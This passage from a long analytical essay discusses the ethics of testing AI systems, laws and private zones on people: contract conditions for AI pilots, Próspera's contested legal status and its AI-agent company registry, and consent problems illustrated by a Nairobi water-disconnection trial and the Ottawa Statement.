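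Nantote's stated reason for the final refusal was that the Council of Ministers had never lifted the suspension. A government is entitled to refuse a trial on its territory, and this one had good reason to be angry if researchers were preparing to start without permission. But the next researchers can't learn from a refusal on those grounds whether screening and a placebo would have been enough.

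### Terms for an AI pilot

Most of these conditions can become clauses in a contract between the sponsor of an AI pilot and a clinic, school or ministry.

| Condition | Possible term for an AI pilot |
|---|---|
| Responsiveness | The host names the problem to solve and how it will judge success |
| Fair benefits | A minimum package, such as a licence, training or a share of revenue |
| Standard of care | Nobody loses a nurse, teacher or other proven service because of the pilot |
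| Compensation | Local insurance that pays without proof of fault and covers bystanders |
| Post-trial access | Continued service at an agreed price, or a funded handover |
| Oversight | A body independent of the sponsor can switch the system off |
| Publication | A public plan before the start, and all results and serious incidents afterwards |

The standard of care needs the most adaptation. AI trials seldom withhold a proven treatment that saves lives. It is more likely that a clinic given a chatbot will send its nurse elsewhere, and patients in the pilot will lose a proven service. The choice of comparison group still raises the same question as in the AZT trials. A ministry with no doctors to send to a village may reasonably want to know whether a chatbot is better than nothing. But if nurses with a printed checklist already do the job well and cheaply, the trial should compare the chatbot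 with them.

Data also raises a problem the older codes barely address. The January vaccine protocol would have put the anonymised trial data in a public repository. An AI company can use patients' records to train a commercial model, and it is very hard to remove what the model has learned from them. Before the pilot starts, the contract should therefore specify who stores the records, whether the sponsor may train other products on them, and what the host can keep and use when the sponsor leaves.

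The power to stop a pilot should belong to someone who doesn't gain from continuing it. Bandim's research team would have set up its own safety board to advise the lead researcher. A hospital testing a chatbot needs more than an advisory board. It should be able to turn the system off without the sponsor's permission, and the hospital and the sponsor should agree beforehand how many dangerous answers will end the test.

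### Where the conditions fail

These terms suit a product with identifiable users. They work less well for a law or a city-wide system, partly because individual residents cannot opt out.

The standard of care has no obvious equivalent for a new law. Nobody knows which rule works best for companies run by AI agents, and a city usually can't randomly assign its residents to two different liability laws. It could introduce some systems district by district and compare the results, but people and businesses move between districts.

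A fund could compensate a person arrested because a camera misidentified them, or a supplier left unpaid by an AI-run company. It is harder to compensate residents who stop attending protests because of the cameras, since nobody can identify them all or put a price on what they have lost. If the pilot itself reduces liability, as in El Salvador, requiring compensation contradicts what is being tested, unless the state or an industry fund pays the victims.

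Patients may want post-trial access to a drug that helped them, but people on a government risk list are more likely to want their scores deleted. Ending a legal experiment also leaves behind contracts and companies that exist only because of it, and somebody has to decide in advance what happens to them.

Publication, a fixed end date (as in Delaware's proposal) and an independent body with the power to stop the pilot still make sense as conditions for laws. These conditions make a bad law easier to remove, but they don't establish that whoever passed it had the right to impose it.

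### Making funders enforce the conditions

A condition has little value if nobody enforces it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to enforce conditions where regulators are weak. They estimate that dedicated funding for AI in development totals 350–600 million dollars a year, mostly from about a dozen institutions, and they know of none that makes independent evaluation a condition of its funding.

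They propose five clauses for grants, loans and public contracts:

- An independent evaluation, paid for out of the project's budget, that is stricter for systems with more power over people.
- A focus on what happens to those people, with local experts and communities involved.
- AI risk checks within the funder's normal vetting and impact studies.
- A right to publish the findings, agreed before there are any.
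- Spending on open tools that don't depend on one supplier.

The right to publish matters most, judging by the experience of the researchers who audited the Latin American model that scores children for risk. They delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. The model predicted which children would enter a programme that separated them from their families, because its developers found this the easiest outcome to predict, but many abused children never enter such a programme. The developers advertised a score of 0.94 out of 1 for ranking children by risk, yet at the alert threshold the model missed about one in four of the children who were later separated. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although its training data had excluded them. Without publication, outsiders cannot find out whether the ministry fixed any of this.

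Galdon Clavell and Magaard point to medical journals as a precedent. In 2005 the journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, and registrations tripled within two years. They also cite a study in which the share of large American heart trials reporting a benefit fell from 57% to 8% after registration became mandatory. This suggests that researchers had previously been choosing which results to emphasise. But the study covered only 55 trials, and because it compared earlier trials with later ones, better standard treatment could explain part of the fall.

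The proposal is sound but limited, and it is probably affordable. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that all thirteen of Eticas's lighter assessments produced useful findings, but funders should ask someone who does not sell audits to check the cost and quality.

Its main weakness is that it relies on the funder wanting to know the results. In Guinea-Bissau, the American funders insisted that the trial would continue after the host government had stopped it. The institution that paid for the child-risk system did ask for an audit, which is unusual, but the public never saw the result. Funders like to report successes, and an evaluator who hopes for more work may avoid embarrassing them. A funder could reduce this problem by letting a separate body choose the evaluator and giving the report to the host government and the public at the same time.

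Grant conditions also do not bind a company that pays for its own pilot. If xAI and the Salvadoran government pay for Grok in schools themselves, no outside funder can require an evaluation. The government could write the same clauses into its agreement with xAI, but enforcement would again depend on a government that is eager for the project.

### Too strict or too weak?

Some researchers think conditions like these prevent useful work. Insurance, review by two ethics committees and years of continued service cost money, and a small Kenyan team building a crop-disease app may be less able to afford them than a large American company. A sponsor may also abandon a test that would have helped people. Bandim's researchers can point out that they added screening and a placebo and still lost the trial, and that they won't be able to run it once every baby gets the birth dose.

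Matching the conditions to the risk answers the objection about cost. A maths tutor that children can ignore needs a data agreement and a way to complain, whereas a diagnostic chatbot needs insurance and a body that can stop it. Guinea-Bissau is also a poor example of conditions stopping a trial. The researchers' revised plan met WHO's main demands on paper, and ministers refused it for other reasons.

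Critics on the other side think that conditions make bad projects look respectable. The January plan supports this view. It had local ethics approval, written consent from parents, insurance, a safety board and a promise to publish, and it would still have left some babies of infected mothers without a cheap vaccine. An AI company could meet the same conditions and still make a country dependent on its software, which worries Birhane.

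This criticism is the more serious of the two for AI, because hardly anyone checks AI systems after launch and a company can easily break a promise unnoticed. That is a reason to prefer conditions that outsiders can verify. A journalist can ask an insurer whether a policy exists, or read a contract to see who may switch off the system, but has no comparable way to check a company's commitment to responsible innovation.

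## Próspera: a private zone under contested law

Próspera, a private zone, began on the Honduran island of Roatán and has a second site at the mainland port of Satuyé. It has its own company registry and arbitration centre, and it now lets AI agents form companies. In September 2024 the Honduran Supreme Court ruled that the law behind the zone had been unconstitutional from the beginning, but Próspera continues to operate.

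Disputed authority is partly a moral problem, because nobody should try an untested rule on people without the right to make rules for them. It also makes an experiment harder to learn from. People who deal with the zone cannot be sure which of its promises a court will honour, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a business failed because of the zone's rules or because of the dispute over them.

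### How Honduras made and repealed the zones

In 2011 the Honduran Congress amended the constitution to permit "special development regions", which were supposed to put Romer's plan for new cities into practice. Romer agreed to lead a commission that would oversee them. In September 2012 he learned that the government had signed an agreement with private investors without showing it to the commission, and he withdrew.

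A month later the Supreme Court struck down the regions 13 to 2, mainly because they gave away too much of the state's sovereignty over its territory. In December Congress removed four of the five judges on the court's constitutional chamber. All four had voted against the regions, though Congress said it removed them over a ruling on police vetting. In 2023 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that the removals had violated the judges' rights.

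Six weeks after removing the judges, Congress amended the constitution again, this time to permit zones for employment and economic development, or ZEDEs. A ZEDE law passed later in 2013 let each zone have its own civil law, taxes and courts, and put a national committee, CAMP, in charge of approving and supervising the zones. The Supreme Court, with new judges in its constitutional chamber, upheld the system in 2014.

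Honduras Próspera Inc.'s *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025) describes in detail what happened next, but only from one side, since it is the main written argument of the zone's American developer and two related companies in their case against Honduras. By this account, Honduran officials approached the founders, Erick Brimen and Gabriel Delgado, and spent months persuading them to invest. The developer filed its formal application on 29 December 2017, and the committee approved it the same day. That was fast for a new jurisdiction, even though the two sides had been discussing the plan since September. The zone began with 4.7 acres.

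The ZEDE law also let the developer propose the zone's chief executive, called the technical secretary. The developer chose Tristan Monterroso, a pastor from Roatán who owned 3% of the company. Monterroso put his shares in a blind trust, and the committee appointed him in August 2018. Two days later he signed the zone's charter.

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in 2021 after promising to abolish the zones. In April 2022 Congress unanimously repealed the ZEDE law and voted to remove the zones from the constitution. The constitutional change needed a second vote in the next annual session, which Castro's government never secured. The Supreme Court then went further than Congress, ruling by 8 votes to 7 that the whole system was void *ex tunc* (from the day it began).

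### Which court to believe

The developer argues that Castro's government had packed the court that issued the 2024 ruling, and that a member of her extended family led the court. It adds that the court admitted it had never before made a ruling retroactive in this way. Even someone who dislikes the zones can see a fair complaint here, because cancelling everything retroactively is harsh when a country's highest court has upheld a law and investors have spent money relying on it.

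Opponents can make a similar complaint about the 2014 ruling. Congress had purged the constitutional chamber after its judges blocked the earlier version of the plan, and their replacements approved the new one. Each side relies on a court that the other considers packed, but the opponents have stronger evidence, because an international court has ruled that the 2012 removals were unlawful.

Opponents also point out that Juan Orlando Hernández led Congress when it removed the judges and then promoted the zones abroad as president. An American jury convicted him of drug trafficking in 2024, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025. His conviction damages the reputation of the zones' main sponsor, but it does not show that the law was flawed.

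The developer also denies that the repeal had popular support, citing a post-election poll in which only 3% of Castro's voters gave opposition to the zones as a main reason for their vote. The issue therefore decided few votes, but voters could still have disliked the zones. Many members of Congress from parties that had opposed Castro also backed the repeal.

The founders knew that the law might not last. Delgado had signed an agreement to develop one of the special regions of 2011 and lost the project when the court struck them down. According to Honduras Próspera Inc., officials assured him that the new law would not meet the same fate. He and Brimen insisted on guarantees, perhaps because of this risk, but a government's guarantees don't show that it had the constitutional power to give them.

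The 2024 ruling is the law in Honduras for now. The zone's authority was weak from the start and has weakened further, though its developer may still deserve compensation for relying on what officials told it.

### The claim against Honduras

In December 2022, the developer and its partners filed a claim for compensation with the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that hears cases between foreign investors and states. They filed under CAFTA-DR, the trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now* notes that they had not challenged the repeal in Honduran courts. They originally asked for about $10.7 billion, roughly a third of Honduras's annual economic output.

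The ZEDE law guaranteed that investors would keep their rights for at least ten years after any repeal, and that they would receive any better treatment Honduras gave under an international trade agreement. Honduras later signed an investment treaty with Kuwait that guaranteed the ZEDE rules for 50 years. Próspera's investors argue that the ZEDE law, and a similar clause in CAFTA-DR, extend those 50 years to them. If they are right, Honduras must keep honouring the law in Próspera for decades or compensate them, even though Congress repealed it in 2022.

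The developer also has a separate stability agreement, dated March 2021. In 2017 officials had told Brimen that a zone's technical secretary could sign such agreements as Honduras's representative. The developer nominates the technical secretary, so on that reading it could pick the person who promises it stability on the state's behalf. At the time, Brimen's investment firm warned the committee that investors would probably not accept the technical secretary's signature alone as enough legal protection.

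The investors have since cut their claim sharply. They now want 1.63 billion dollars if Honduras does not restore their rights, Law360 reported in *Island City Investors Want Honduras To 'See Reason' Or Pay $1.63 Billion* (2026). Their valuation experts estimate that the business would have been worth 1.69 billion dollars without the repeal and is now worth about 64 million, and the claim is the difference. Almost all of it is the value of an unbuilt city, so it depends heavily on how likely the tribunal thinks the plan was to succeed.

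Honduras has lost its attempts to end or narrow the case early. In February 2025, the tribunal ruled that the investors did not have to go through local courts before filing (Mealey's, *ICSID Tribunal Rejects Honduras' Objection To Island City Investors' $10B Claim*, 2025). Honduras then asked the tribunal to hear other objections in a separate first phase, including that Próspera was not set up in accordance with the ZEDE law. The tribunal refused in *Procedural Order No 6* (ICSID, 2026) because it could not examine how the zone was created without also examining how Honduras had behaved. It has not decided whether the zone was lawful.

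Even if the investors won their whole case, Próspera would not become legal in Honduras. A state can owe compensation for cancelling something its own constitution forbade. Under CAFTA-DR, a tribunal that orders a state to restore property must let it pay damages instead, so Honduras could lose the case and still keep the zone closed, though at a high price.

### What changed in 2026

Castro's government withdrew Honduras from ICSID in 2024, which did not affect cases already under way. President Nasry Asfura, who took office in January 2026, reversed the withdrawal. ABC Color's *Honduras formaliza su regreso a organismo de arbitraje de inversiones* (2026) reported on 17 July that the country had formalised its return, and Proceso Digital's *Blindadas futuras inversiones, tras vigencia del retorno de Honduras al CIADI* (2026) reported that membership took effect on 16 August. The return reassures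 future investors, but it does not revive the ZEDE law. In September, Cruz's *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (2026) still described the zones as legally void.

On the same day in July, the economy minister, Eddy Ordóñez, signed an agreement with Próspera's current technical secretary, Jorge Colindres. The agreement recognises the zone as a go-between for international investors, according to *Próspera*, an editorial by Pineda (2026) for the Honduran station Radio Progreso. Pineda, who opposes the zones, argues that the deal lets Próspera represent the whole country in economic matters, which is probably an exaggeration. But it is odd for a ministry to sign anything with an official whose post, according to the Supreme Court, never legally existed.

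Two months later the attorney general, Dagoberto Aspra, filed a criminal complaint with the public prosecutor against Colindres and Alberto Hernández Franks, whom Próspera had sworn in as its "civil prosecutor". Quintero (2026), in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*, reports that the complaint alleges treason and usurping public functions. Aspra cites the 2024 ruling and argues that no appointment made under a void law can be valid. A complaint asks prosecutors to investigate and is not a charge.

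Próspera responded by proposing talks that would include the attorney general's office (El Heraldo, 2026, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*). A few days earlier, Gabriela Castellanos, head of the National Anti-Corruption Council, had also called for talks, starting from the court's ruling (Ortega, 2026, *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para resolver situación de las Zede*). Opponents reject such a compromise, and Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), which is hostile to the zones, described popular movements mobilising against them in late October.

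Both of the government's moves may help the investors' case. The investors can present the July agreement as evidence that Honduras still accepts the zone, and the criminal complaint as more of the harassment they already allege. To end the experiment cleanly, the government would need its ministries and lawyers to agree on whether the zone legally exists.

Aspra also said that the arbitrators would visit Roatán and La Ceiba in October to inspect the investments. ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 5* (2025) schedules the main hearing for 20–28 September 2027. Several earlier steps ran one to five weeks late, and arbitrators often take many months to decide after a hearing, so Próspera's status could stay unsettled until 2028 or later.

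### How Próspera makes its rules

A council of nine, including the technical secretary, approves the zone's rules. Decisions need a two-thirds majority, so the four members the developer chooses can block any change but cannot pass a rule alone. This veto protects the developer's investment, but it also stops residents from voting out a rule the developer wants to keep.

The developer, Honduras Próspera Inc., also profits from governing. It describes its two main businesses as real estate and "governance-as-a-service". The zone can hire a private company to provide its public services under a contract of up to 50 years, and everyone who lives or does business there must sign up with that provider. If the provider governs badly, it mainly risks losing customers and land value, while an ordinary mayor could be voted out.

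A business in a regulated industry, such as a clinic, can adopt the code of a foreign country on Próspera's approved list, write its own code and ask the council to approve it, or operate under general common-law duties, which let injured people sue for negligence. These options give firms room to experiment and may spare a foreign company from learning an unfamiliar system.

As with Kenya's borrowed AI bill, the text of a code is easier to copy than its enforcement. If a clinic on Roatán adopts Norway's rules, no Norwegian inspector will visit it and no Norwegian authority can suspend its doctors. Próspera relies largely on liability insurance to make up for this. Regulated businesses must carry it, and an insurer has a reason to charge careless firms more or refuse to cover them.

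This can work well for familiar risks. An insurer with records of thousands of building sites knows roughly how much a missing handrail costs in claims, but it knows far less about a new gene therapy or a company run by software. An insurer has no reason to worry about harm that nobody can prove, or that appears after the policy has ended. If a treatment slightly raised a patient's risk of cancer 15 years later, the premium would probably not reflect it.

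Civil disputes go by default to the Próspera Arbitration Center, which belongs to the same group of investors. The center is also one of the three claimants against Honduras, and in that claim it seeks to regain its right to hear these disputes. Someone with a grievance against the developer has good reason to want a judge with no connection to it, although the center's arbitrators may be fair and businesses in many countries choose private arbitration.

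The national committee supervised all of this and could dismiss a technical secretary. In 2022, Honduras repealed the law under which the committee worked. Próspera insists that its rights survived, but it designed its rules around a national supervisor and now runs without an effective one.

### The gene therapy and the missing evidence

The best-known product tested in Próspera is a gene therapy from Minicircle, an American start-up. A clinician injects plasmids, small rings of DNA, into the patient's fat. Some cells take them up and for a time make extra follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth. The company hopes this will build muscle and slow ageing. In the United States, Minicircle would need permission from the Food and Drug Administration before testing the product on people.

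Minicircle ran a small trial without a placebo group and sold the treatment for about $25,000. Its customers included the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, who published his own measurements. Most of the results published so far come from the company and its customers.

Such results do not show whether the therapy works. People who pay 25,000 dollars to gain muscle tend to exercise, watch their diet and take other supplements, so many would improve without it. A year-long placebo-controlled trial with 50 volunteers in each group could have answered much of the question. Próspera's rules allowed Minicircle to run one but did not require it. Detecting rare or delayed side effects would take a much larger group and years of follow-up.

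Most of the people taking the risk were foreigners who could afford it, unlike the usual case of a company testing a risky product on the poor. Hondurans were unlikely to be harmed or to benefit, since the price is roughly eight times the country's average yearly income. The case is a disappointing test of the zone's rules. It shows that light regulation can bring a product to customers sooner, which was already clear, but it does not show that insurance and a choice of regulatory codes keep patients safe.

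The legal dispute also makes the zone's other results hard to interpret. Its investors say that the repeal hurt their fundraising and kept businesses away. If so, slow growth since 2022 is not proof that the zone's rules are bad. Any success since then is also hard to credit to the rules, because the firms that still come are willing to operate under a law that the Supreme Court has struck down, and they may be unusually tolerant of risk or unusually keen to avoid regulators. The zone had about two years of normal operation before the repeal, much of it during the pandemic, which is too little to judge a legal system.

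### Companies formed by AI agents

Próspera has nevertheless started a new experiment in which an AI agent can form a company there from start to finish through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Próspera calls this "legal personality, not personhood". The agent gets no rights of its own but acts through the company, which can hold records and enter into agreements.

The procedure keeps some ordinary safeguards. Próspera checks identities, screens for people under sanctions, asks who ultimately owns the company and keeps a record of what happens. A developer can connect Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to the registry to draft applications or check whether a company is active.

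Próspera said in the zone's newsletter, The Prosperity Press' *May in Próspera* (2026), that it was exploring an "AI agent sandbox" in which agents would form companies, pay taxes and gradually acquire more legal personality. It had already shown residents a live demonstration and asked for their views. The plan is unfinished and separate from the company formation available today.

"Sandbox" is a generous term for Próspera's test so far, because its published descriptions include no closing date, no limit on the number of companies, no measure of success and no provision for a company's debts if the test ends. Delaware's proposal covers most of these points. Próspera has moved faster, and it could still publish its terms before it lets agents do more than form companies.

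### An unpaid supplier

Suppose an AI agent forms a company in Próspera called Coral Homes and orders $40,000 of timber from a supplier in San Pedro Sula, on the mainland. The timber arrives and Coral Homes uses it. But the agent has overestimated the company's sales, and Coral Homes has only $2,000 left when the bill is due.

The agent owes nothing, because it is software and has no property. If Coral Homes is a valid company, the company owes the money. Its human owner normally does not, because companies exist partly to protect owners from company debts. The supplier could pursue the owner for fraud, or under a personal guarantee if the owner had given one. Insurance is unlikely to help, because ordinary liability policies cover injuries and damage, not unpaid bills.

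Where the supplier can bring its claim depends on the contract. If the contract sends disputes to Próspera's arbitration centre, the supplier may win there, but it would need a Honduran judge to enforce the award before it could seize a bank account on the mainland. The judge might enforce the award as ordinary private arbitration, or refuse because the centre got its powers from a void law. If the contract has no arbitration clause, the supplier can go straight to a Honduran court, where the judge will have to decide whether Coral Homes legally exists.

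| What the judge decides | Who owes the $40,000 | What the supplier can expect |
|---|---|---|
| The company is valid | Coral Homes | $2,000 |
| The company is void, so its owner was trading personally | The owner | Up to $40,000, if the owner can be found and can pay |
| The company is void, but the judge treats it as real because people relied on it | Coral Homes | $2,000 |

Many legal systems hold people personally liable if they do business in the name of a company that doesn't exist, so a void registry could help the supplier. The owner might then argue that it was the agent doing business, since the agent chose the timber, wrote the order and agreed the price. A judge would probably still hold the owner responsible for setting the agent to work, but there is little case law on this anywhere, and a small supplier may not want to pay for a test case.

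The supplier cannot resolve any of this in advance. It can look up Coral Homes in Próspera's registry and see that the company is active, but that only confirms the company's status according to Próspera. A careful supplier would demand payment before delivery, and some would refuse to deal with any company from the zone, even an honest one.

The risk is also unevenly spread. If Honduras closes the registry and Coral Homes has an American owner, that owner may be able to bring a treaty claim, as the zone's developer has done. The timber supplier has no treaty that would let it take a claim to an international tribunal. It never agreed to test a new kind of company, and it may not have known it was dealing with software.

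Próspera could reduce this risk without waiting for the arbitrators. It could make each agent-formed company deposit money with a bank outside the zone, or require a named person to guarantee its debts up to a fixed amount. Coral Homes would cost more to set up, but the supplier could collect under a contract that does not depend on the ZEDE law.

### Investment, jobs and the neighbours

The developer's best defence, apart from the treaties, is that the zone has brought money and work to a poor country. Honduras Próspera Inc. says it and its partners have raised more than $166 million and created thousands of jobs. The law required 90% of the zone's workers to be Honduran. The company had hoped to raise $500 million by 2025 and blames the government for the shortfall.

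These figures come from a party that wants compensation, and the tribunal has not yet tested them. The investment figure is fairly specific, and Honduras can challenge it with bank records, but the money raised from investors may not all have been spent in Honduras. The jobs claim is vaguer, because thousands of jobs over several years could include many short building contracts. A yearly count of people on the payroll would be more informative. The government once expected the ZEDEs to create 200,000 jobs, and they have created far fewer.

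In July 2026 Próspera said that Merck Life Science intended to work with it on biotechnology, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera Biohub anuncia intención de Merck Life Science para impulsar biotecnología* (2026). If that leads to a laboratory with Honduran staff, it will be a real benefit, but the announcement should not be counted as an investment yet.

The benefits and costs are easiest to see in Crawfish Rock, the village next to the original site. Honduras Próspera Inc. says that 40% of the community depends on the zone. It also says it has provided running water, English lessons, an after-school programme and transport for older pupils, who would otherwise walk an hour and a half to the nearest school. The company quotes several Hondurans who are grateful for their jobs, and one who calls the zone one of the best things ever to happen to Roatán. There is no reason to doubt their sincerity,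 but the company chose the quotations, so they cannot show how common the feeling is.

Other residents have opposed the zone, and their main fear is losing their land. The ZEDE law allowed the state to expropriate property for a zone, and some families in the village worried that they would lose their homes as Próspera grew. The developer has promised not to take land this way, but the villagers had reason to want more than a promise, because the company planned from the beginning to expand far beyond its first few acres. The repeal and the court's ruling have removed the state's power to expropriate for a zone, at least for now. But the investors are asking the tribunal to restore all their rights under the ZEDE law, and if a Honduran government agreed to that in a settlement, it might bring back this power too.

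Water has been another source of conflict. The company presents the village's water supply as one of its contributions, while opponents in the village have objected to depending on the company for a necessity. A family may be glad to have the water and still resent that a private developer controls it, especially if the family wants to criticise the developer.

Dependence also makes opinion in the village hard to measure. If four in ten people rely on the zone, some may keep their complaints to themselves. The company says its supporters are afraid too: its first technical secretary resigned after an assassination attempt, and one of its witnesses must remain anonymous because of threats. An independent survey with confidential answers would be better evidence than testimony from people chosen by either side.

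A similar dispute concerns Satuyé, where Próspera wants to attract industry and data centres. Pineda objects that the land belongs to the Garífuna, an Afro-indigenous people, and that nobody consulted them beforehand. Pineda also warns that new building will compete with residents for already scarce water and energy. The plans are not final, so it is unclear how much the projects would use, but data centres can need a great deal of both.

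None of these neighbours is a party to the arbitration. The tribunal's rules let outsiders apply to submit a written opinion of up to 15 pages, in both English and Spanish, but the arbitrators do not have to consider it. Under the original timetable, applications were due by 1 July 2026, about three months before the arbitrators planned to visit the island.

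## Who can consent to a rule or a city-wide system

The villagers of Crawfish Rock and the timber supplier in San Pedro Sula could both complain that Próspera's rules affect them although nobody asked them first. A researcher testing a pill has to ask each participant for consent, but it is less clear how a sponsor would do this when testing a law or a system that covers everyone in a town.

### Why asking everybody fails

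Informed consent works in medicine because one patient can refuse a drug without stopping anyone else from taking it. But a city cannot switch off a street camera for one pedestrian, and a face-recognition system has to scan people's faces to check whether they have opted out.

The city could treat any refusal as a veto, but then almost nothing would go ahead. Suppose that each of a town's 10,000 residents has a 99.9% chance of agreeing to a pilot, independently of the others. The chance that they all agree is:

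0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

That is about one in 22,000. Giving everyone a veto would also keep the existing rules in place, though they never had unanimous support either. Some of the people a pilot will affect, such as next year's visitors, are not there to ask.

Sponsors therefore rely on substitutes, such as a signed contract, people's decision to live in the place, permission from whoever is in charge, or a decision by the community as a whole.

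### Signing a contract

Próspera asks people who join the zone to sign an Agreement of Coexistence. Próspera ZEDE (2021) issued one version for people who live there and another for "e-residents", who can do business and own property in the zone but can visit only for limited periods. Those who sign confirm that they have had an adequate opportunity to learn about the zone's charter and rules, the ZEDE law, the Honduran constitution and the criminal code. They also consent to as much "delegation of popular sovereignty" as the zone needs to govern them.

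Someone who moves in also accepts these terms:

- Hondurans pay 260 dollars a year and foreigners 1,300. The zone may reset the fee each year to the price of a fifth of an ounce of gold for Hondurans and a full ounce for foreigners. At the gold price of September 2026, that would be about 890 and 4,460 dollars.
- Residents must take reasonable steps to support themselves and their dependants without subsidies from the zone, welfare or charity.
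- Nearly all disputes with the zone go to private arbitration. A resident who objects to the default arbitration centre within seven days can have the American Arbitration Association's international branch handle the case instead.
- During a "beta testing" period, normally the first year, the zone can end the agreement for any reason with 60 days' notice.

In return, residents get promises that ordinary citizens rarely have. Most people never agreed to the laws they live under, and a new parliament can raise their taxes. Próspera may not apply a new tax law to existing residents unless it lowers their taxes. It may not change a resident's bill of rights without that person's separate written consent, even after a referendum. If the zone harms someone by deliberately breaking these promises, the usual cap on its liability does not apply. For an adult who understands the agreement and has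 somewhere else to live, this is clearer consent than citizenship normally involves.

Few people will read a constitution and a criminal code before renting a flat, though, and leaving is harder than it looks. Residents can cancel with seven days' notice, but they and any dependants must then move out at once, and they must sell any property in the zone within a year at most. If they miss the deadline, the zone can start a forced sale without a further hearing and give them the proceeds minus costs and debts. They can keep the property by becoming e-residents, but that means signing another agreement with the same government and remaining under its authority.

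E-residents also acknowledge that related people may control the zone, its service provider and its default arbitration centre, and they give up any claim based on that conflict of interest. The agreement's stated reason is the zone's "startup government" nature.

A contract cannot deal with people who never sign it. Children have to leave if a parent's agreement ends. An outsider with a grievance has slightly more protection, because residents make a standing offer to arbitrate that anyone they harm can accept by email. For example, if the owner of Coral Homes had signed as an e-resident, the timber supplier might be able to accept that offer. The right is useful and optional, but it only lets the supplier complain after being harmed, without giving it a say beforehand.

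Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *honduras autoridades anuncian que proyecto duna residences en zede próspera no cuenta* reports that the neighbours had no say either, because the Próspera zone was set up at Crawfish Rock without freely consulting the Black English-speaking indigenous people there in advance. ARCAH, an environmental group, accused the developers of putting up a huge building there without the necessary permit. The law restricts building in the area because of its ecological importance. Residents of the new flats can sign to accept risks to themselves, but they cannot authorise damage to the village's surroundings.

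### Moving in, or staying put

Romer wanted new cities on almost empty land partly so that everyone in them would have chosen to come. The argument is a good one when applied to newcomers, because giving up a home and a job to live under new rules shows more commitment than ticking a box.

Staying in a place is much weaker evidence of consent. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that anyone who lives in a country, or even travels on its roads, tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied in 1748 that a poor worker who speaks no foreign language and lives from one day's wages to the next has no real choice about leaving. Hume compared this worker to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who can escape the captain's authority only by jumping into the sea.

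Economics supports Hume here. If moving would cost a family 5,000 dollars, the family will put up with almost 5,000 dollars' worth of harm before it leaves. Staying shows only that the harm is smaller than the cost of moving, and poor families usually find that cost hardest to pay.

El Imparcial's *Un inversionista tecnológico de 47 años quiere convertir el 12% de una* (2026) reported in December that the investor Olivier Janssens wants to turn 12% of the Caribbean island of Nevis into a private city called Destiny, permanently free of tax, with its own courts, rules and security force. People who move there will have chosen it, but the island's 13,000 residents, many of whom are worried about the plan, would have to live beside a powerful new city whether they wanted to or not. Those who objected could get away from it only by leaving the island.

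### Permission from whoever is in charge

The case for relying on official approval is persuasive when the officials answer to the people who bear the risk. If an elected council builds a road that some residents hate, those residents can vote against the council at the next election. A health ministry may also understand a chatbot's risks better than most patients do.

Consent given on other people's behalf fails when whoever gives it has power over them but does not represent them, as in a trial in the informal settlements of Nairobi. The city's water and sewerage utility was short of money because many customers did not pay. Coville, Galiani and colleagues worked with it to test two ways of collecting the debts (*Enforcing Payment for Water and Sanitation Services in Nairobi's Slums*, 2020). Utility staff visited some customers to encourage them to pay. The utility sent others notices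 with a credible threat to cut off their water, and it cut off properties that still did not pay. The researchers chose the groups at random and followed landlords, tenants and whole compounds, where several households rent from one owner and share a connection.

The visits had no detectable effect, but the threat of disconnection increased payments significantly. Landlords made up for the cost by renting out more space. According to the paper's summary in IHSN, a catalogue of survey data, the researchers concluded that enforcement raised revenue "without incurring large social or political costs". Nine months later they found no effect on tenants' mental well-being, on relations between tenants and landlords, or on how fair landlords thought the utility was.

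These results are useful to a utility but give little information about the days without water. A tenant who spent a week carrying water from elsewhere might well report normal well-being nine months later. If landlords housed more tenants in the same compounds, the crowding may also have harmed people who owed the utility nothing.

The paper caused an outcry in August 2020. Critics objected that tenants, including those who had paid their rent on time, lost their water because of their landlord's debt, and that nobody had asked them whether they would take part. They also pointed out that water is essential to health and that Kenya's constitution guarantees a right to it. Many saw the trial as another case of well-paid foreign researchers experimenting on poor Africans.

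The researchers replied that disconnection was already the utility's policy for customers who did not pay, so they had not invented a punishment to study it. The notices warned people in advance and made the procedure more transparent. The researchers could add that unpaid bills hurt other poor families, because a utility without money rations water and connects fewer homes.

The reply is reasonable but incomplete. If the utility would have cut off the same properties at the same time anyway, the trial did tenants no extra harm. But Coville and colleagues had presented the study as a test of whether fear of the political consequences makes utilities reluctant to disconnect anyone. A policy that a utility seldom enforces does tenants little harm until someone enforces it, so some tenants probably lost their water because of the trial.

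A library record shows that the working paper by Coville and colleagues went offline for revision, with a note promising a new version shortly. It returned in 2020 as *Financing Municipal Water and Sanitation Services in Nairobi's Informal Settlements* (Coville, Galiani and colleagues, 2020), a title that dropped the words "enforcing" and "slums". VoxDev's *Pipe dreams* (2020), which introduces a talk by one of the researchers, had described the visits as "shaming" landlords, whereas the revised paper calls them "face-to-face engagement". The *Review of Economics and Statistics* published the study under the same title (Coville, Galiani and colleagues, 2025).

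### What the Ottawa Statement adds

A cluster randomised trial assigns whole groups, such as schools, clinics or villages, by lot. The main ethical guidance on these trials is the Ottawa Statement, which the Canadian ethicist Charles Weijer and an international group of researchers published in 2012. It covers health research, but its reasoning applies to any cluster randomised trial.

Under the statement, anyone whose interests a study may affect can count as a participant, including people whose surroundings the researchers deliberately change. Tenants whose water supply depends on the trial would count as participants. Researchers must get participants' informed consent unless an ethics committee waives the requirement. The committee may do so only if the study would not be feasible without the waiver and poses no more than minimal risk.

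The statement calls people such as headteachers, village chiefs and hospital managers "gatekeepers". A gatekeeper with legitimate authority can give permission for a group to take part, but cannot consent on behalf of its members. If the trial may seriously affect the group's shared interests, researchers should also consult the group about the design.

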